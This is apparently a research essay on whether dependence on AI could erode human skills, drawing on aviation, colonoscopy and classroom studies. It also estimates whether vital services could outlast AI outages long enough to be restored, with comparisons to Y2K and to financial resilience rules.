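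She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or, if that wasn't possible, training them on simulators. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to learn general ways of solving problems. She didn't think training would be enough for failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers couldn't automate the response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

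The crash of an Air France flight over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 fits her argument closely. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The speed readings recovered within a minute, but the crew had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

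Some skills fade faster than others without practice. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or working out which instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that Bainbridge was more right about thinking than about manual control. If that is right, relying on AI could weaken the skills a fallback needs, because AI mostly replaces thinking.

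### Losing a skill

The pilots in Casner's study had learned to fly without much automation and then stopped practising. The best evidence that AI can have a similar effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who misses fewer adenomas prevents more deaths.

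A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

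A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
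|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it.

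The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had months to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, doctors could regain their skills during a long outage but might still perform worse on its first day.

People may also become less willing to work unaided. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked American adults to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. This comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who did badly early on, and weak participants in the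 AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people, based exclusions on an unaided test, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The AI group probably missed some practice, or got used to quick answers and didn't want to try. Participants received the same payment whether they were right or wrong, so they had much less reason to try than a nurse or a grid operator in an emergency.

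### Failing to learn it

Beginners could be a larger problem, because they have no old skill to recover. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam with no help. Some classes practised with their notes and textbooks, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some with a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and instructions to give only hints.

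The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, which had used neither (about 27 out of 100 instead of 32). Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the control group, so its hints prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more.

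An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores, because the most common kind had little effect on students' results on the matching exam questions. The scores were probably lower because students asked for answers instead of working them out. Students also didn't realise they had learned less. The experiment's main weakness is that each exam came straight after the practice, so it shows how much students gained from one session and not what they could do a year later.

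Two small experiments found the same pattern in programming. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote a program with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group got higher marks for the program (89% against 69%) but lower scores on a quiz two days later (39% against 52%). Right after the task, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted. People remember less of a program they didn't write, so the quiz may exaggerate how much programming they failed to learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI averaged about 50% on a test without it, compared with 67% for the others, and they hadn't finished the work significantly faster.

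In a much larger and longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and compared those who had started to use AI with those who hadn't yet. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder. Within six months, scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, but the full loss took about two years to appear, so a short experiment wouldn't have measured it. This study wasn't an experiment, however. Students chose when to start using AI, and some might have started because they were losing interest in school and would have done worse anyway.

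Other studies have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test taken afterwards without any help, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. Some students broke the rules by looking things up during the first test, more often in the AI group. Leaving out those who admitted it roughly halved the first gain, but nobody broke the rules in the second test.

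Other experiments support this result. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 of them and found an average gain that would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In one of the more favourable studies, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% with none. But these hints are closer to Bastani's tutoring version than to the chatbot most students use at home.

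Two differences probably explain most of the conflict. The American students could finish early, but those allowed AI worked about as long on average as the others, whereas the Chinese students saved 19 minutes on each assignment. The American students also mostly used AI as a tutor. Among those who used it, 61% only asked it to explain or help, and 9% only had it do the work. That 9% wrote much better essays than the control group while they had AI, but no better a week later. In the Chinese study, about 80% of AI users seemed to be having AI do their homework, and they accounted for most of the loss.

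People can therefore learn well with AI, but many won't unless something makes them. The American students could win money by doing well on the tests, while the adults solving fractions earned nothing extra for learning. Of the adults who had AI, 61% mainly asked it for answers. Nobody knows how many of the hundreds of millions of people using AI use it to learn and how many mainly ask for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage data cover millions of conversations but don't include what anyone learned.

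### One working lifetime

A profession could lose the ability to work without AI even if none of its members forgot anything. Suppose the same number of people join every year at 25 and retire at 65. Suppose also that everyone who joined before AI arrived keeps the ability to work without it, but nobody who joins later learns how. Then t years after AI arrives, the share who can work without it is 1 − t/40. The table also shows the share if one newcomer in five does learn.

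| Years after AI arrives | Can work without AI, if no newcomer learns | Can work without AI, if one newcomer in five learns | Youngest person trained before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 25 |
| 10 | 75% | 80% | 35 |
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 45 |
| 30 | 25% | 40% | 55 |
| 40 | 0% | 20% | None left |

Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have those skills.

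The decline is gradual but would be easy to miss, because work done with AI could look as good as ever. It is also slow to reverse. If the profession noticed in year 30 and taught every newcomer from then on, the share would stay at 25% for another ten years, because experienced people would retire as fast as trained newcomers arrived. It wouldn't reach 100% until year 70. Retraining people in mid-career would be quicker, but all the teachers who had learned before AI would be at least 55.

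The example is deliberately extreme. In the experiments, people who had learned with AI did somewhat worse on their own but could still do some of the work. Students who began a four-year degree just before ChatGPT appeared graduated in 2026, so most professions are only in the first few years of the table. But the example also assumes that firms keep hiring beginners. If they hire fewer, as the American employment figures suggest they may be doing, the remaining experts will have fewer people to teach. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of patent lawyers in which practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. AI could therefore improve today's experts while doing little to train new ones.

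### Skills that nobody misses

Societies have always given up skills, usually without regret. Few people can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and they spent the time they saved on learning something more useful. Teachers worried that pocket calculators would ruin children's arithmetic, but in 2003 the mathematics educator Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies and found that calculators hadn't hindered the development of mathematical skills. By this argument, anyone who wants doctors or programmers to practise without AI has to show that they will someday need to.

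People could safely neglect mental arithmetic partly because calculators work independently and hardly ever fail together, so someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another. Schools also kept teaching children to add and multiply. When people rent AI from a few companies, one failure can affect everyone who uses the same service. A model that runs on a person's own laptop is more like a calculator, and if such models became good enough for most work, the case for practising without AI would be weaker.

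Navigation by the stars is a better comparison, because satellite navigation can fail for a whole fleet at once. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation for about 17 years and brought it back in 2015. Naval careers often last around 20 years, so by the same reasoning as in the table, only about 15% of the academy's graduates still serving would have taken the old course. The navy could still revive the skill because the academy that trains officers for American merchant ships had never stopped teaching it. The new lessons took only a few hours.

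Both sides can cite this example. The navy dropped a skill and later restored it with little effort and no disaster in between. But it acted before it needed the skill, a neighbouring institution had preserved it, and the basics are quick to teach. A country couldn't train a new generation of surgeons or grid engineers in a few hours, and it could hardly start after the AI had failed. The American college experiment suggests that AI might teach forgotten skills well, but it couldn't do so during an outage.

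Maintaining a skill has drawbacks too. Suppose a hospital made its inexperienced doctors do one colonoscopy in twenty without AI, and the Norwegian figures held. Out of every 1,000 patients, 50 would have an unaided examination, and in about four of those the doctor would miss a growth that AI would have helped to find. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded videos, though the hospital would still have to pay for their time.

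## Whether services could be restored before the damage became lasting

The fifth premise of the case for sudden collapse is that people could not manage without vital functions for as long as it would take to restore them. Doctors who can still work without AI can look after patients while engineers repair a failed system, but only while the hospital has power, water and medicines.

### Buffer time and restoration time

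Suppose a function can continue for B days after its AI system fails. The AI returns after R days, and a substitute would be ready after S days. People go without the function only if B is shorter than both R and S. An outage becomes a collapse if people go without essential functions until the damage is permanent or nearly so. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) uses a similar rule for firms that suddenly have to stop using a piece of software, for example because of a court order. The firm provides a reduced service until the order ends or a substitute is ready.

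A fallback that replaces only part of a lost service still makes reserves last longer. If a water plant has ten days' worth of chemicals and still gets 60% of its usual deliveries, its stock only has to cover the missing 40%, so it lasts 10/0.4, or 25 days.

There are hardly any published figures for how long vital services could manage without AI. The figures in the table are for how long they could manage without more basic things, such as lorries or outside help. The food and water figures come from *When Trucks Stop, America Stops* (2006), by the American Trucking Associations, which had an interest in showing how much people need lorries.

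| Function | Buffer time | What the figure measures | Likely fallback if only AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | About 3 days | The cash that Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities advise households to keep, according to the European Central Bank (2025) | Banks check payments with fixed rules, or hold some of them |
| Hospital care | 4 days | How long the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, asks them to plan for without outside support | Staff read scans and write notes themselves |
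| Water treatment | 2–4 weeks | How long American plants could supply drinking water without deliveries of chemicals | Operators use ordinary control software or work by hand |
| Food delivery | About 3 days | Time until serious shortages in shops if lorries stopped | Shops order what they sold the week before |
| Software maintenance | 2 weeks | The time a 2021 US directive normally gave federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already using | Programmers write fixes more slowly |

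A loss of AI would use up these buffers only if it also stopped the lorries, the pumps or the staff. But buffers can be much shorter than those in the table if something else fails. In the August 2003 blackout, Cleveland's water pumps had no backup power, and parts of the city lost water within hours.

Restoration times can also add up. Suppose power takes one day to restore, card payments two days and food deliveries one day. If crews can work on all three at once, shops have food again after two days. If payments need power and deliveries need payments, crews must restore them in order, which takes four days, longer than the three-day buffer for food. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can make repairs harder to organise, and how slow repairs then prolong the failure. If two functions each need the other, neither may restart until someone finds an independent way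 to start one of them, as operators do when they black-start a grid.

### Why AI is easier to restore than a grid

A utility that loses a large transformer may wait two years or more for a new one, while an AI company that loses a model's files can copy them from elsewhere. A model made of a trillion one-byte numbers takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can move in under 15 minutes.

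Users may also be able to go back to an older model, as most did when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5. This helps when a new model is faulty or banned, but much less when the servers fail. During the outage of 3 September 2026, three generations of Anthropic's Opus models had errors at the same time, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A firm can avoid that problem by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, on its own machines. Nobody can withdraw a copy the firm already has, though the model will often be less capable than the best commercial ones.

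Finally, users can switch to another supplier. The main technical difficulty is the prompt, the instructions that a firm writes for its model and often adjusts over months. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave models prompts that had been optimised for other models, and accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average compared with each model's usual performance. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) also found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models. But one model's prompt failed on all five of the others, so a firm can't assume that its own will transfer.

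Moving a whole product takes longer than moving one prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months to move to a new model version the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests and a standard procedure. Even a couple of weeks is longer than the buffers listed in the table for payments, hospitals and food. A firm that might need to switch in an emergency therefore has to do most of the work beforehand.

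Most firms get some practice at replacing the AI models they use. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), suppliers retire commercial models roughly every 12 months, and every product built on them has to switch to another model before the old one is withdrawn. By Manheim's reasoning, these forced switches are useful because they regularly reveal which products can't switch. But firms know the date in advance and can usually choose a newer model from the same supplier, so a planned retirement is easier to handle than a sudden loss.

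### What could slow restoration down

Copying a model is quick, but running it requires available chips. Suppose three suppliers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. If two fail, the third can handle only 100 of the 240 requests, or 42%. It could serve everyone by switching to a smaller model that needs a third of the computing for each request, but the answers would be worse. If it did nothing, the extra traffic might make it fail too. Claude went down for two to three hours on 2 March 2026 after the app's popularity alone had caused a week of unusual demand. IBTimes Australia's *Is Claude Still Down?* (2026) reports that businesses using Claude through their own software mostly kept their service, so in a real shortage ordinary users might lose theirs first.

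Restoring the supply of new chips would take far longer. In March 2021 a fire damaged part of a Japanese chip factory owned by Renesas, and the factory took about three months to return to full production. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and if a war or an earthquake destroyed one, replacing it could take years. Chips already installed would keep running in the meantime, unless the same event destroyed them too.

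A flaw shared by many AI models would be worse than a shortage of chips, because more chips wouldn't fix it. According to Daily Sabah, experts warn that backups and alternative suppliers may have the same weaknesses as the systems they replace. If a common training method left a vulnerability that let attackers take control of a model, older models and rivals' models might have it too. Companies could restrict what the models did while they looked for a fix, but training new ones could take months.

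A backup can even cause the failure. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) attributes the November outage at Workday, a payroll company, to an unintended link between its main databases and its disaster-recovery systems. More than 10,000 companies lost service.

The most troubling possibility is that engineers would need AI to repair AI. Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) reports that when Claude failed, people joked that programmers would have to write code themselves. Programmers can still do that, but if they lost the ability, R would depend on a tool that wasn't available until the repair was finished. Engineers would also need more than the model. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* lists the prompts, company data, access keys and identity systems that an AI service may need before it can do useful work again.

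### Losing AI for a day, a month and a year

Suppose every AI system in the world stopped at once, including fraud filters and models on people's own computers, while everything else kept working. This would be much more severe than anything that has happened, and operators could not restore services by copying models or switching suppliers.

A one-day loss of AI would be shorter than every buffer in the table. On 3 September, three chatbots failed, including ChatGPT and Grok. All three were working again about six hours after the first failure, with no reports of lasting harm. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's outage and xAI blamed its Memphis computing centre for Grok's, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. An analyst at the research firm IDC told ITPro that AI usually speeds up business software and is rarely an essential part of it. If he is right, a day without AI would mostly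 mean slow work, long queues for customer service and some blocked payments.

The exceptions would be jobs that people can't delay at all. United Airlines had to hold flights on 16 November because pilots couldn't get the final weight of their aircraft, Kerravala reports. A delayed flight does little lasting damage, but an AI system that controlled a power grid second by second would also have almost no buffer, and its failure could cause serious damage within minutes.

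A month is longer than any buffer in the table, so much would depend on how quickly people could find a substitute. A bank could write simple fraud rules within days, and a supermarket could order by hand from last month's sales. Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* found that experienced developers did routine work slightly more slowly during the ban, but found no systematic change in their overall output in the short run. Less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes to suggest that it had been holding them back. But ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so developers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it.

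Work would also pile up. Suppose an office receives 100 cases a day and can process 110. Losing one day leaves 100 cases, which take ten days to clear at 10 extra a day. Losing 30 days leaves 3,000 cases, which take 300 days. In general, if λ cases arrive each day, the office can process μ a day, and it stops for D days, the total time that cases spend waiting is

λD²μ / 2(μ − λ).

Because total waiting grows with the square of the outage's length (D²), an outage 30 times as long causes 900 times as much waiting. If staff could do half the work by hand during the month, the backlog would take 150 days to clear. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* notes that a system can be back online long before the business is back to normal.

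Eslamimehr argues that firms underestimate the cost of long outages because they multiply the cost of an hour by the number of hours. An airline in one of his examples reasons this way and chooses to run a reduced service while it waits, which is the worst of the four options in his full model. The airline and its data are invented, but real managers could easily make the same mistake. On the third day of a month-long AI outage, nobody would know how long it would last, and a firm that expected AI back the following week might not start on a substitute until its buffer had run out.

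Software maintenance might suffer less than one would expect. Programmers would fix flaws more slowly, but attackers would have lost their AI as well.

In a year-long outage, people would have time to hire staff, rebuild old software and teach the simpler skills, but not to train new surgeons. By the end of the year, most services would probably be running again in some form, at a higher cost. AI companies without other income would go bankrupt, and there would very likely be a recession. Whether the economy collapsed would depend mostly on the first few weeks, because people can't wait a year for food or water. If people found makeshift ways to supply both through the first month, they would have time to improve those methods as the outage continued.

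It is hard to think of anything that would remove AI for a year and leave everything else intact. A government ban would probably exempt hospitals and power companies. A war that destroyed most of the world's data centres would probably destroy power stations and ports too. The longest losses of AI are therefore likely to come when people are also short of what they need to cope without it.

The fifth premise currently looks false for nearly all vital functions if only AI fails, because people could restore some version of each function without restoring the AI. It would become more plausible if firms scrapped the alternatives to AI, or if the same event also cut off power, communications or fuel.

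### The year 2000 problem

Many people expect institutions to adapt long before AI becomes that dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, nuclear power and medicine all became safer as people learned from failures, but they reply that institutions can improve and still fall behind. The work on the year 2000 problem was the best-known attempt to prepare a whole economy for a software failure.

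To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Banks might miscalculate interest, and people feared that power stations and aircraft would fail. Firms and governments spent years finding and correcting these dates, and some companies brought programmers out of retirement because few younger ones knew the old languages. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations would spend about $100 billion on this work between 1995 and 2001, or roughly 1% of one year's national output.

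Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until May, because the computer kept running.

People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was wasted, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and South Korea, had hardly any more trouble, and neither did many small firms that had done nothing. He thought many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders of the work answer that programmers found and fixed thousands of real errors during testing, and that the countries that spent little used fewer computers or received corrected software from foreign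 suppliers. Both sides are probably partly right, since an organisation could need the repairs and still pay too much for them.

Either reading counts against the fifth premise. If the preparations were necessary, institutions repaired a flaw in much of the world's software before it did serious harm, and if they weren't, people could fix most of the failures after they happened.

The comparison with the year 2000 problem is less comforting in two respects. Programmers knew decades ahead when the error would occur and what it would be, but nobody knows when a major AI failure might come or what might cause it. Programmers could also read and correct the faulty code. The flaw in an AI model may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code, so repairing a model after it fails could take longer.

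### Measures and rules

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 are mostly for organisations to keep B long and S short. After the November outages, the Georgia Tech researcher Saman Zonouz called for manual fallbacks, gradual updates and tested ways of reversing them, Daily Sabah reports. Shelby wants firms to practise their manual fallbacks so that these don't end up existing only on paper. In his example, a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions is safe while its call centre could take over, but each year the bank will be tempted to employ fewer people there.

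The evidence for manual operation comes from other kinds of failure. In March 2019 ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Its smelters kept production close to normal by working manually, but the division that shapes the metal into finished parts produced only about half its usual output in the first week. The attack cost roughly $70 million, but the company recovered without paying the attackers.

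Neither Shelby nor Zonouz says what these fallbacks would cost, so this is only a rough estimate. In a survey that Eslamimehr cites, over 90% of mid-sized and large firms put the cost of an hour's downtime above $300,000. At $300,000 an hour, a firm that spent $3 million a year on staff who could work without AI would break even if they saved it ten hours of downtime a year. Most AI outages don't stop a whole firm, however, so many firms would decide that the staff weren't worth the money. Those firms would be ignoring the harm to everyone else, which is why Manheim expects too little spending on resilience.

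Keeping a second supplier ready is cheaper. If a prepared team needs two weeks to move a product to another model, and models are retired once a year, this might take about 4% of the team's time. Shelby recommends building software so that a firm can swap the model without rewriting the rest. But Thoughtworks calls automatic switching between models "potentially problematic" and would prefer the product to fall back on something simpler, such as keyword search.

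A second supplier is useful when only one fails, which is the more common case, but it may help little when both fail at once. In September, Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several companies, had problems because Grok and Claude were both down, IBTimes Australia reports.

Finance has the strictest rules. British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services, set a limit on how long each can be disrupted, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. In effect, firms have to estimate B and show that R or S is shorter. Shelby explains that these rules took full effect in 2025 and apply to AI as they do to any other technology. But a limit on the length of an outage doesn't cover a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers, as the Sheffield computer did. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate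 a model can become before they treat it as having failed.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires similar testing and lets authorities supervise critical technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 of these suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has a comparable scheme, and in July 2026 Shelby reported that observers expected it to cover major AI companies. Before firms sign a contract for an important function, the European law requires them to consider whether too much depends on one supplier. But it doesn't limit how many banks may use the same model, so banks could each pass their own assessment and still all fail together.

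There is little evidence yet on whether these rules work. In March 2025 a committee of the British parliament published figures showing that nine large banks and building societies had at least 158 failures in just over two years, lasting 803 hours in total. The average failure lasted about five hours, well within the three-day buffer for payments. But the firms were still preparing for the rules during those two years, and none of the failures disabled several of the largest banks for days, which is the situation the rules are meant for.

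Water companies, hospitals and large food firms in the European Union also have to plan for disruption, under a broader cybersecurity law called NIS2. Unlike the rules for British banks, NIS2 doesn't require them to set a maximum outage for each service and prove that they could keep to it.
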